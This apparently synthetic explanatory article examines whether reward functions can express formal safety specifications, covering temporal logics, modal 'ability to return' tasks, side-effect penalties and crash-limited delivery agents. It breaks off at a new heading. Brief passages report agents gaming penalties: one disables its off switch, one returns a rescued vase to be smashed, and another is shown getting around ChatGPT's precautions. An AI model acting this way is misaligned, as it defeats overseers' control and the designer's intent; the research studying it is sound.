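# Formal safety specifications for AI beyond reward functions

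## What a safety specification is, and when a reward function expresses it

In reinforcement learning, an AI system, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each step the agent takes, and a learning algorithm looks for behaviour with a high total. The practice rests on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004: all that people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal.

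A formal safety specification is a requirement written in a mathematical language, so that a system either satisfies it, fails to satisfy it, or satisfies it to a bounded degree. Engineers routinely write such specifications for robot controllers and medical device software. A designer can restate some of them as reward functions but not others, and which ones depends partly on what counts as restating.

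### A grid world and its vocabulary

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example from the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A robot moves on a grid four cells wide and three high. One cell is a wall, one contains a fire and one is the goal. The robot starts in the bottom left corner, and the run ends when it enters the fire or the goal. When it tries to move up, it succeeds with probability 0.65 and otherwise slips left or right, with probability 0.175 each.

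This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states (the eleven open cells), actions (the four moves), and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A policy is stationary if the choice depends only on the present state, and deterministic if it involves no chance. The robot has four moves in each of nine cells, so there are 4⁹, or 262,144, deterministic stationary policies. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, and a single policy can produce many of them because the robot sometimes slips.

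Suppose the reward is +1 for entering the goal, −1 for entering the fire and 0 otherwise. The discounted return of a trajectory is the sum

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a run that enters the goal on its fifth move has a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and one that gets there on its tenth move has about 0.39. The expected return J of a policy is the average of G over the trajectories that the policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. Ranking all policies by J gives a policy ordering.

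We can also compute J, the value of a policy, from how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The reward function assigns a score to each single step, so we multiply each count by the score for that step and add up the results.

### Describing runs instead of pricing steps

A designer may prefer to describe the runs she wants. Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from simple statements such as "the robot is in the fire", joins them with "not", "and" and "or", and adds four operators about time:

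- next φ: φ holds at the following step;
- always φ: φ holds now and at every later step;
- eventually φ: φ holds now or at some later step;
- φ until ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

"Always not fire" requires only that the robot stay out of the fire. "Not fire until goal" requires it to reach the goal without entering the fire first. On this grid, "eventually goal" is equivalent because entering the fire ends the run, but the two formulas would differ in a building where a robot could drive through a fire and carry on. Operators also nest. "Always eventually at the charger" requires the robot to keep returning to the charger, while "eventually always at the charger" requires it to eventually stay there forever.

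An LTL formula is true or false of a single trajectory, and one can rank policies by their probability of satisfying it. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared seventeen ways of stating an objective and found that neither LTL nor ordinary reward can express everything the other can. Some formulas rank policies in an order that no reward function reproduces. Conversely, a reward function can put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment, but an LTL formula cannot, because it gives each policy a value of either 0 or 1.

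### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper, makes the case for applying such specifications to advanced AI. It argues that tests can find failures but cannot give high assurance that none remain. Its example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated over several months and whose precautions users got around within a day of its release. The paper proposes that a safety-critical system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is an algorithm that provides an auditable proof or numerical bound that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

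For the robot, the world model is the list of slip probabilities, the specification might be "the probability of ending in the fire is at most 1%", and the verifier is a program that calculates this probability for a given policy. Formally, a specification is a function that takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. The world model may contain a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If the engineers know only that the robot slips with a probability between 0.3 and 0.4, the model can include every value in that range, and the verifier then has to check that the policy meets the specification for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour the same way, as a range of things people might do.

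A guarantee of this kind depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven to satisfy a specification over n steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 100, this lower bound is about 0.905. One objection is that the world is too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and theirs makes them explicit, which seems right. They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This reply is weaker because people might be unable to interpret such a model, and they concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict where the model has to cover people.

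In formal methods, the part of computer science concerned with proofs about programs and hardware, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens, and any violation is visible after finitely many steps. "Always not fire" is a safety property because no later move can undo entering the fire. "Eventually goal" is a liveness property instead, because the robot may still reach the goal however long it has wandered. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important requirements on a system whatever their form, and the ten cases below follow this broader usage.

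A specification, they write, may use probabilistic temporal logics (which limit the probability of a temporal property), causal counterfactual queries (about what would have happened had something been different), or hyperproperties (properties of a set of trajectories taken together), "which reward functions cannot typically express". Their framework treats bounded reward functions as a special case of specifications but excludes unbounded ones, because it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that the pressure to optimise stops. An agent that earns a point for every paperclip always has a reason to make another, whereas the robot gains nothing by reducing the probability of fire further once it is under a 1% limit.

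Boundedness is necessary for this but not sufficient. Every return on the grid lies between −1 and 1, yet an agent that maximises it will still keep looking for a slightly quicker or safer route. The permitted range removes that incentive, because within it a probability of 0.993 is as good as 0.999.

### Three senses of "express"

Whether the claim about reward functions is true depends on what "express" means. On the weakest reading, a reward function expresses a requirement if it makes the desired policy optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that this is nearly trivial for a deterministic stationary policy. The designer can assign a reward of 0 to the action the policy prescribes in each state and −1 to every other action. The desired policy then has a return of 0, and any policy that departs from it in a state the agent reaches has a negative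 expected return, whatever the transition probabilities are. To write this reward function, however, the designer must already know the right action in every state.

Even in this sense, reward functions cannot express some specifications. No reward function makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. Nor can one single out the policies that satisfy "always go in the same direction", because a policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies must itself be optimal. Abel and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states that have two actions each, where the acceptable policies choose a different action in each state. Suppose every run passes through both states, whatever the policy. Let the actions be worth x₁ and x₂ in one state and y₁ and y₂ in the other, after discounting. The acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable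 ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples depends on what a policy would do in a state that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats policies that differ only in such states as interchangeable because their outcomes are the same, which is reasonable if safety is about outcomes. This objection does not apply to the two-state example, where the policies produce different runs. Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random, 200 for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function. Because people don't choose requirements at random, this result is little evidence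 of how often reward functions fail to express real ones.

A second, stronger sense requires the reward function to reproduce the whole policy ordering in a given environment. Skalse and Abate prefer this sense because training in a complex environment, such as robotics, seldom finds the optimal policy. The designer instead gets one of the many worse policies, so the reward function has to rank those correctly too. The 0 and −1 recipe does this badly. With γ = 0.9, a robot that makes a wrong but harmless move at every step can lose as much as 10, while one that follows the plan until it is beside the fire and then steps in will, in most runs, lose less than 1. The recipe therefore ranks the robot that walks into the fire above the one that makes only harmless mistakes.

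For a finite environment, Abel and colleagues show how to check whether a suitable reward function exists. The value of a policy is a sum of visit counts times rewards, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. A standard linear programming solver can therefore find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. They tried the method on the grid with two very cautious policies as the target. Under these policies, a robot in a cell next to the fire makes a safe sideways move and relies on a slip to carry it onward. With the constructed rewards, a common learning algorithm soon found one of the two policies. With the usual rewards of +1 and −1, it learned a policy close to them but not the same as either, so the obvious reward function had made slightly different behaviour optimal.

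The third sense asks for one reward function that reproduces the ordering in every environment. Skalse and Abate call two objectives contingently equivalent if they rank policies alike under one transition function, and robustly equivalent if they do so under all of them. The gap is real even for a short list of environments: Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments and yet have no single one that works in all. (When Subramani and colleagues write that one formalism can express another "in all environments", they mean something weaker, since they allow a new reward function for each environment.)

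Skalse and Abate think it is fair to require one reward function to work across environments, because a designer who writes a new one for each environment needs detailed knowledge of that environment, which reinforcement learning is meant to make unnecessary. This argument is somewhat weaker within guaranteed safe AI, where a world model is already available and one could recompute the rewards from it. But then most of the specifying happens in the recomputation. Unlike an ordinary reward function, a safety specification takes the world model as an input. The claim that reward functions "cannot typically express" these properties would often be false if "express" is read in the first sense. The claim is well supported for policy orderings, which are the subject of the results that Dalrymple and colleagues cite from Skalse and Abate and from Subramani and colleagues.

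### What a requirement can be about

Requirements also differ in what one has to look at to judge them, as five examples on the grid show.

| What the requirement is about | Example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| One trajectory | The robot never enters the fire. | The run itself |
| Probabilities over trajectories | The robot enters the fire in at most 1% of runs. | The policy and the transition function |
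| Available alternatives | From every cell it visits, the robot could still get back to the start. | The transition function, including moves the robot never makes |
| A changed past | Had the robot gone up on its third move, it would have missed the fire. | The record of the run and a causal model of the slips |
| Several trajectories compared | The robot takes the same route whichever of two parcels it is carrying. | At least two runs, side by side |

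LTL expresses requirements on a single trajectory. Limiting a probability requires a logic such as probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), whose formulas are true or false at a state depending on how likely a temporal property is to hold from that state. LTL also cannot express what the robot could have done instead, because, as Skalse and Abate note, its formulas can only describe what actually occurs. For example, imagine two copies of the grid, one of which has a door that locks behind the robot. The robot may make the same moves in both, but it could have gone back only in the copy without the locking door.

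The transition function alone is not enough to work out what would have happened if the past had been different. Suppose the robot went right on its third move, slipped, and ended in the fire. To work out what would have happened if it had gone up, we need to know whether it would still have slipped, and a probability of 0.35 is not enough to determine that. A structural causal model is enough, because it defines each variable by an equation in its direct causes and a random term, so we can change the move while holding the random term fixed.

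The parcel requirement is a hyperproperty. No single run can violate it, because any route is acceptable if the other parcel would have taken the same one. An ordinary reward function scores each run separately and averages the scores, so it has no term for a difference between two runs. The designer could make the robot comply by rewarding one particular route, but that would rule out every other route the requirement allows.

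## A robot that must always be able to return

Suppose a building manager lets a robot go anywhere, provided that it can always get back to where it started. The robot doesn't have to go back. If it does, that shows it could. But if it never returns, a record of its movements isn't enough to tell whether it always had a way back or lost it at some point.

Skalse and Abate call tasks of this kind modal, a term from philosophy. A categorical fact concerns what is the case, while a modal fact concerns what could or must be. For example, "nothing travels faster than light" is categorical, while "nothing can travel faster than light" is modal, and stronger. An ordinary reward function scores the agent's actions and where it takes them, so it covers only categorical facts.

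### A reward that depends on the transition function

Skalse and Abate define a modal reward function R◇(s, a, τ) to express modal tasks. It gives the reward for taking action a in state s when the transition function is τ. In one of their examples, the agent gets 1 for reaching a goal and −1 if it ever enters a state from which it cannot return to the initial state. The transition function determines which states those are.

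A robot starts in a hall beside a room where it has work to do. In the hall it can wait or enter, and in the room it can work or leave. We compare two environments that differ only in what "leave" does. With an ordinary door, it returns the robot to the hall, and with a door that locks behind the robot, it has no effect. The modal reward is 0 for each step in the hall and 1 for each step in the room, minus 2 for each step at which the robot can no longer reach the hall. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering and staying gives a total discounted reward of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 with the ordinary door and −9 with the locking door.

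| Policy | Modal reward, ordinary door | Modal reward, locking door | Any ordinary reward R, either door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter and stay | 9 | −9 | R(hall, enter) + 9 · R(room, work) |
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 0 | 10 · R(hall, wait) |

The modal reward ranks entering above waiting when the door is ordinary, but below waiting when the door locks. No ordinary reward function can do this, because it gives identical trajectories the same total reward. A robot that enters and stays never tries to leave, so its trajectory is the same in both environments, as is the trajectory of a robot that waits. An ordinary reward function therefore ranks the two policies the same way in both environments, even though only the locking door prevents the robot from returning.

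A designer could avoid this problem by adding the type of door to the state, since the two trajectories would then differ. But in a building with many doors, she would still have to work out which combinations of locks keep the robot from returning, and that again depends on τ.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, uses pairs of environments much like these. In one pair, the agent steers a point mass past an obstacle that pulls the mass inward. The pull is stronger than the agent's maximum force in one environment and weaker in the other. The geometry, rewards and penalties are the same in both, so if an agent does worse only where it cannot escape, the cause must be irreversibility and not a harder route.

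Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 3 that, for any modal reward and any single transition function, some ordinary reward function is contingently equivalent to the modal reward. No ordinary reward function is robustly equivalent to it unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

The proof is two lines long. For a known environment, fixing τ and setting R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, τ) gives an ordinary reward function, which here is 1 per step in the room if the door is ordinary and −1 if it locks. The impossibility follows from the definition of "vacuous", since a modal task is vacuous if a single ordinary reward function gives the right ranking under every τ. The theorem therefore doesn't identify which modal tasks are vacuous, and we need an example like the door to show that keeping a way back is not. A modal reward can be vacuous even if its numbers vary with τ. For example, if it only doubled every reward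 in buildings with locking doors, it would still rank the policies in each building as before.

### A formula for "could"

Computation tree logic (CTL) is a branching-time logic. Its formulas describe the whole tree of possible continuations from a state, whereas an LTL formula describes a single branch. In CTL, each temporal operator comes with either A, "on every path", or E, "on some path". With G for "always" and F for "eventually", the requirement is

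AG EF start

or, in words: on every path, always, some path leads to the start. The nearest LTL formula, "always eventually start", would oblige the robot to keep going back.

For a finite model, a program can find the states that satisfy "EF start" by searching backwards. It begins with a set containing only the start state, then repeatedly adds every state in which some action could lead to a state already in the set, until there are none left to add. The search adds the hall and then the room if the door is ordinary, but only the hall if the door locks. The program then checks whether the robot ever leaves the set.

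"Some path" must range over what the environment permits, or in Skalse and Abate's phrase, "possibility according to the transition function". One common way to check a policy is to fix it first, which leaves a smaller model containing only the moves that the policy makes. In that model, a robot that enters the room and stays has only one path, which never leads back to the hall. "EF start" is then false in the room even when the door is open, so the check rejects a robot that could have left at any time.

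The opposite mistake is to let "on every path" also cover every path the environment permits. With the locking door, one permitted path enters the room and ends there, so the formula is false even for a robot that waits in the hall. To judge a policy, "on every path" must cover only the runs that the policy can produce. Running the backward search on the full model and then checking the policy's runs against the result gets both ranges right.

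CTL also ignores how likely a path is. A robot that could get home only through a one-in-a-million series of lucky slips still satisfies "EF start". A designer who wants the robot's return to be more likely needs a logic that can place one probability limit inside another, as in the aircraft case below.

### Computing the reward for each environment

Once the backward search has finished, a designer can easily write an ordinary reward function that penalizes every step outside the set. One might therefore object that Theorem 3 is harmless, since she can compute such a reward for each environment. Skalse and Abate reply that, for this task, she would have to list by hand all the states from which the robot can reach the start.

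"By hand" overstates the difficulty, because the search is automatic and takes little computation if the model is small enough to store state by state. But the search requires a model, so nobody can run it for a building whose doors are untested, and a reward function written before anyone tries them can't include the result.

The robot might instead learn as it goes whether it can return. In an appendix, Skalse and Abate outline a method in which the agent estimates, alongside its main task, how well it could do at returning to the start. The agent multiplies its task reward by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with this estimate and equals 0 where return is impossible. Algorithms such as Q-learning can evaluate one way of behaving while the agent follows another, so the agent can learn the estimate without repeatedly going back to the start.

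Skalse and Abate leave testing this method to others, and the formula has a flaw when task rewards are negative. If every step has a reward of -1, multiplying by 0 raises the reward for steps in a locked room to 0, which gives the robot a reason to get itself trapped. A separate penalty for losing the ability to return would avoid this.

A robot may also discover a locking door only by getting locked in. It can make that mistake safely in a simulator, but the simulator may be wrong about the real doors. Skalse and Abate see this possible error as a reason to use modal tasks. If a simulation understates some danger, an agent that has learned to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state has a margin for error that it would lack if it had learned to avoid only the unsafe states themselves.

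### Penalties for lost options

Before Skalse and Abate described modal tasks as a class, researchers were already penalising agents for losing options. They wanted to prevent side effects, the damage an agent does because its reward function omits it. The simplest such penalty applies when the agent can no longer reach its starting state. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves that preserving this ability limits how much value the agent can destroy, as measured by the reward function the designer should have written. Roughly, an agent that can return to its starting state can still do whatever it could have done at the outset, only later. The paper adds that irreversible changes often make it impossible to preserve the ability to return.

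"Start" could mean a place or a complete state of the world. If it means a place, the robot can break every vase in the corridor and still satisfy the requirement. If it means a complete state, breaking a single vase violates the requirement permanently. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes problems with the second reading. Once a robot has broken one vase, it receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Under a strict constraint, it could never make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. It also has a reason to stop other people from eating their food or otherwise changing things.

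Their alternative, relative reachability, compares the robot's present state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing. The penalty is

d(s, s′) = average over all states x of max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

where reach(s, x) is 1 if the robot is already at x, shrinks as the journey from s to x gets longer, and is 0 if no journey is possible. Only losses count. The robot receives its task reward minus a weight times d.

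Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on small grids, scoring the robot from 0 for unsafe behaviour to 1 for the best possible. In one grid, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside. The robot scored 0 with no penalty, and also with a penalty for making the baseline state unreachable. Even after taking the longer route, it can't restore the original state exactly, because pushing the box back leaves the robot on the other side of it. With relative reachability, the robot scored close to 1.

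The choice of baseline mattered as much as the choice of measure. In a sushi restaurant, a robot with no penalty usually left a customer's dish alone and scored 0.8. A robot penalized using relative reachability, with the starting state as the baseline, took the dish off the conveyor belt before the customer could eat it and scored 0. Changing the baseline to what would have happened if the robot had done nothing removed the incentive to take the dish.

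*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which considers how well the robot could still do at other tasks instead of which states it could still reach. The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. The penalty for an action is the total change, up or down, in the best return available under each of them, compared with doing nothing for that step. Five random functions were enough to prevent side effects in the paper's experiments.

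The method passed all five of their test grids, and relative reachability failed two. In one, the robot disabled its off switch, because staying switched on is a gain in ability and relative reachability penalises only losses. In the other, it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. However, Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would pass both tests if it also counted gains and used their step-by-step baseline. The comparison is therefore mostly evidence about those two choices.

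Results were less uniform in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent can destroy patterns of living cells. Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward function, learned from random exploration. On one task, the agent earned 111% as much reward as an agent trained without the penalty and caused 39% as many side effects. On another, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. When the researchers raised the weight on the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving.

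The step-by-step baseline also has a weakness, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) illustrate in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives the penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break if the robot did nothing, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door behind it. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the beginning of the episode instead, but that brings back the incentive to return the rescued vase to the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that no existing baseline handles both cases. They also point out that doing nothing is a poor standard of safety for a system driving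 a car on a motorway.

Under all of these penalties, an agent will give up its ability to return if the task's reward is large enough. Krakovna and colleagues wanted this so that an agent could still break eggs to make an omelette. The formula AG EF start makes no exception, however large the reward, so a designer who adopts it as a safety specification has to decide beforehand which changes the robot may make permanent.

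More recent work goes beyond penalties. *Learning to Undo* (2025) combines a learned estimate of reversibility with a rollback that undoes bad steps, and reports over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions. The tests covered only two benchmark environments, and most of the benefit came from the rollback, which many real settings don't offer. For software agents, *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a registry that declares how reversible each type of action is, so nobody has to search for a way back while the agent is running. The registry was tested on recorded runs, without rerunning the agents, so we don't know whether it would have made them behave more safely.

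## A delivery agent with a limit on crashes

A company wants its delivery agent to make as many deliveries as possible while crashing in at most 1% of its runs. A crash ends the run. One reward function gives 1 for each delivery, and another gives 1 for a crash. Without discounting, their expected values are the average number of deliveries per run and the crash rate. The company compares three policies: policy A crashes in 0.5% of runs and averages 5 deliveries, B crashes in 1% and averages 6, and C crashes in 1.5% and averages 7. The company wants to rank B first, then A, then C, because B makes the most deliveries within the limit and C exceeds it.

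The obvious way to get a single reward is to subtract a penalty of k deliveries for each percentage point of crash rate.

| Policy | Crash rate | Deliveries | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| B | 1% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 1.5% | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

B scores above A only if 6 − k > 5 − 0.5k, which means k < 2. A scores above C only if 5 − 0.5k > 7 − 1.5k, which means k > 2. No k satisfies both conditions. B lies halfway between A and C on both measures, so its score is always the average of theirs and cannot exceed both.

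### From one penalty to every reward function

A reward that isn't a weighted sum of deliveries and crashes can put A, B and C in the right order, but no reward function orders all policies correctly. If B uses streets that A and C avoid, for example, the designer could reward the agent for driving there and get the order B, A, C. But for any two policies, there is a third whose expected visit counts are halfway between theirs. Let M be the policy halfway between A and C. It crashes in 1% of runs and makes 6 deliveries, so the company must rank it level with B. A policy's value is the sum of each reward times the expected number of visits that earn it, so under any reward function the value of M is the average of the values of A and C. If A is worth more than C, then M is worth less than A. B must have the same value as M, so B is also worth less than A, which contradicts the company's ranking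 of B above A.

Skalse and Abate prove the general result as Theorem 1. Suppose an ordering of policies depends only on their expected values J₁, …, Jₖ under reward functions R₁, …, Rₖ. If any single reward function reproduces the ordering, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ does too. This holds because two policies that agree on every Jᵢ must rank equally, so they must have the same value under the single reward function. That value is linear in the visit counts, and a linear function that is equal on every such pair must be a weighted sum of the Jᵢ, up to a constant.

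The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955: if a society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and allowed every probability distribution over them. An agent may have infinitely many possible trajectories, and its policies produce only some of the distributions over those trajectories, so Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof.

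Four corollaries apply the theorem to particular rules:

- **A constraint:** maximise one reward provided that another reaches a threshold. No reward function expresses this unless the two rewards rank policies alike, every policy meets the threshold, or none does.
- **A lexicographic order:** compare policies on the most important reward, and use the next one only to break ties. This fails whenever two of the rewards are neither trivial, equivalent nor opposite.
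- **The worst case:** judge a policy by the lowest of its expected rewards. This fails unless the same reward is lowest for every policy.
- **A count of thresholds met:** this fails as soon as one policy meets a threshold that another misses.

The corollary about thresholds covers the requirement "crash in at most 1% of runs" with no mention of deliveries. A and M both meet it, so they should tie, and C should rank below them. But M's value is the average of A's and C's, so M ranks below A whenever C does.

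### Putting safety first

A lexicographic rule with safety first ranks A, B and C by crash rate, and any k over 2 gives the same order. But no finite k matches the rule for every pair of policies, because the k required can grow without limit as crash rates get closer. For example, the rule ranks a policy that crashes in 0.49% of runs and delivers nothing above A. To match this, k must be over 500. If the policy crashes in 0.4999% of runs, k must be over 50,000.

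Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive this kind of ordering from an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. They show that such preferences require a reward with two components, compared in order. In their illustration, the agent gives up a high reward to lower its probability of ending up unsafe, and takes the high reward only where both routes are equally safe. Optimal policies in this setting keep many convenient properties that they have in ordinary reinforcement learning but lose in constrained problems.

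The rule is too strict for the delivery company. An agent that never leaves the depot has no crashes, so it would rank above every agent that takes any risk. The 1% limit lets the company accept some risk in exchange for deliveries.

### Sets of policies and orderings of runs

Abel and colleagues studied three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of runs of a fixed length. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no reward function can express. The two-state example from the start, in which the acceptable policies choose a different action in each state, gives a task of each kind. It specifies a set of policies, and ranking that set above the rest gives an ordering of policies. If nothing in the environment is random, each policy produces a single run, so the same sums show that no reward function matches the corresponding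 ordering of runs. For some tasks, no reward function works even if the designer can also choose the discount factor or the transition function.

Their linear programming test for whether a suitable reward function exists has a version for each of the three kinds of task, and all run in polynomial time. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares these only with policies that differ from one of them in a single action, which greatly reduces the number of inequalities. If the designer restricts rewards to a finite list of values, however, the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) uses the negative result to discuss what goals mean, treating two utility functions as having the same meaning if they give the same preference ordering.

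Abel and colleagues also consider a looser match, in which every acceptable policy must score above every unacceptable one, but acceptable policies may have different scores. A reward of −1 for each crash and 0 otherwise expresses a single crash limit in this sense, because every policy within the limit scores above every policy beyond it. The drawback is that this reward also ranks A above B, and ranks an agent parked in the depot above both.

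Adding a second threshold rules out even the looser match. If the company also requires at least 6 deliveries, B passes, but A makes too few deliveries and C crashes too often. No weighting of deliveries against crashes ranks B above both A and C. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 workshop paper by Shuwa Miura, which proves that constrained problems are strictly more expressive than single rewards for specifying sets of policies.

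### Whether the limit is a reasonable goal

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that if no reward function expresses a goal, something is wrong with the goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* makes this reply precise with five axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over finite histories of what the agent observes and does.

The first four axioms are the standard ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Completeness and transitivity require a consistent ranking of all lotteries. Independence requires that if we prefer one lottery to another, we still prefer it after mixing both with a third in the same proportion. Continuity requires that for any three ranked lotteries, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that adding the same first step to two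 histories only multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends on that step. The two-state example violates this axiom because the better action in the second state depends on the action in the first.

Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a reward function represents them, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. The paper shows on a small constrained problem that a limit can violate independence and continuity, and the limit on crashes violates both too. The company prefers A to C, but it violates independence by preferring a coin toss between A and C to A itself, because the toss gives a crash rate of 1% and 6 deliveries on average. Continuity fails because no mixture of B and C is exactly as good as A. B alone ranks above A, but mixing in even a little C exceeds the limit and puts the mixture below A.

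If the coin toss selects C, the company is left with a policy it ranks below A and would want to change its mind. The limit may also poorly describe what the company cares about. Raising the crash rate from 1.0% to 1.1% presumably injures about as many more people as raising it from 0.8% to 0.9%, and a fixed penalty per crash reflects that better than a threshold does.

The limit might instead be a condition of the company's licence. A regulator who counts crashes across the whole fleet has no reason to object if half the vehicles use A and half use C. In that case, the threshold is the actual requirement. A defender of the reward hypothesis could still assign a negative reward to losing the licence, but she would need a larger model that records the fleet's crashes so far in its state and includes a description of how the regulator decides. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives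 like these are unreasonable or the axioms are too strict. I don't expect the same answer for every limit.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses biology to argue against the hypothesis. Physiological variables have lethal limits, so a drive such as hunger is more like a minimum to satisfy than a quantity to maximise, and the paper concludes that no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent such a goal. That conclusion seems too broad, because if death ends the run, rewarding each further step of life already gives an agent a reason to stay within the limits. The argument is stronger for limits on averages, such as a crash rate.

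### Training under a constraint

Engineers often need just one good policy rather than the full ordering. For this they use a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises the expected value of one reward subject to limits on the expected values of others. If the model is known and small enough, a linear programming solver can find the best policy exactly, because deliveries and crashes are both linear in the visit counts.

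If the model is unknown, a common method uses a Lagrange multiplier. Let D(π) be the average number of deliveries under policy π and C(π) its crash rate in percentage points. The Lagrangian is

L(π, k) = D(π) − k · (C(π) − 1)

For a fixed k, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of k. The algorithm trains the agent for a while, then raises k if the crash rate is above 1% and lowers it if the rate is below. The designer therefore has to choose only the limit, not the penalty. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) applies this idea to robots with the main reward set to zero. The designer states everything she wants as constraints, and multipliers like k replace the weights she would otherwise tune by hand.

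A multiplier can give the right policy the highest score, but it can't reproduce the abrupt drop in the company's ranking at the crash limit, because any weighted sum changes gradually. Suppose B made 6.5 deliveries instead of 6. With k = 2.5, A scores 3.75, B scores 4 and C scores 3.25, so training favours B, and all three are in the right order. Now consider a policy that mixes B with a little C, crashes in 1.1% of runs and makes 6.6 deliveries. It breaks the limit, so the company ranks it below even the parked agent, which has no crashes and no deliveries. Matching that ranking requires k over 6, but ranking B above A requires k under 3, so no multiplier can do both.

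With the original numbers, it has trouble even with the optimum, because all three policies tie at k = 2. An algorithm that starts with k = 1 learns C, observes a crash rate of 1.5% and raises k. Once k passes 2, it learns A, observes 0.5% and lowers k again. Over time it may average 1% and 6 deliveries without ever settling on a policy that achieves both. Such ties are usual in finite MDPs, where a graph of the most deliveries achievable at each crash rate consists of straight segments. The limit usually falls partway along a segment, and the weighted sum that makes the right policy optimal then gives every policy on that segment the same score.

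*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no linear combination of rewards induces the desired policy, so penalties and standard multiplier methods both fail. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead include the multipliers in the state. According to *Saute RL* (2022), the policy then takes both the ordinary state and the multipliers as inputs, and the multipliers continue to change while the agent acts. The delivery agent would drive as in C while k was low and as in A once crashes had pushed k up. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this procedure samples actions from the optimal policy. However, their constraints are on long-run averages, so the agent can exceed 1% for a while and make up for it later.

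*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) instead adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalises every run that exceeds the limit. If the penalty is large enough, every optimal policy satisfies the constraint. However, this could make the delivery agent too cautious. A run has at most one crash, which counts as 1 against a limit of 0.01, so the method would penalise every run with a crash and push the crash rate well below the allowed 1%.

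### Risk and the limits of averages

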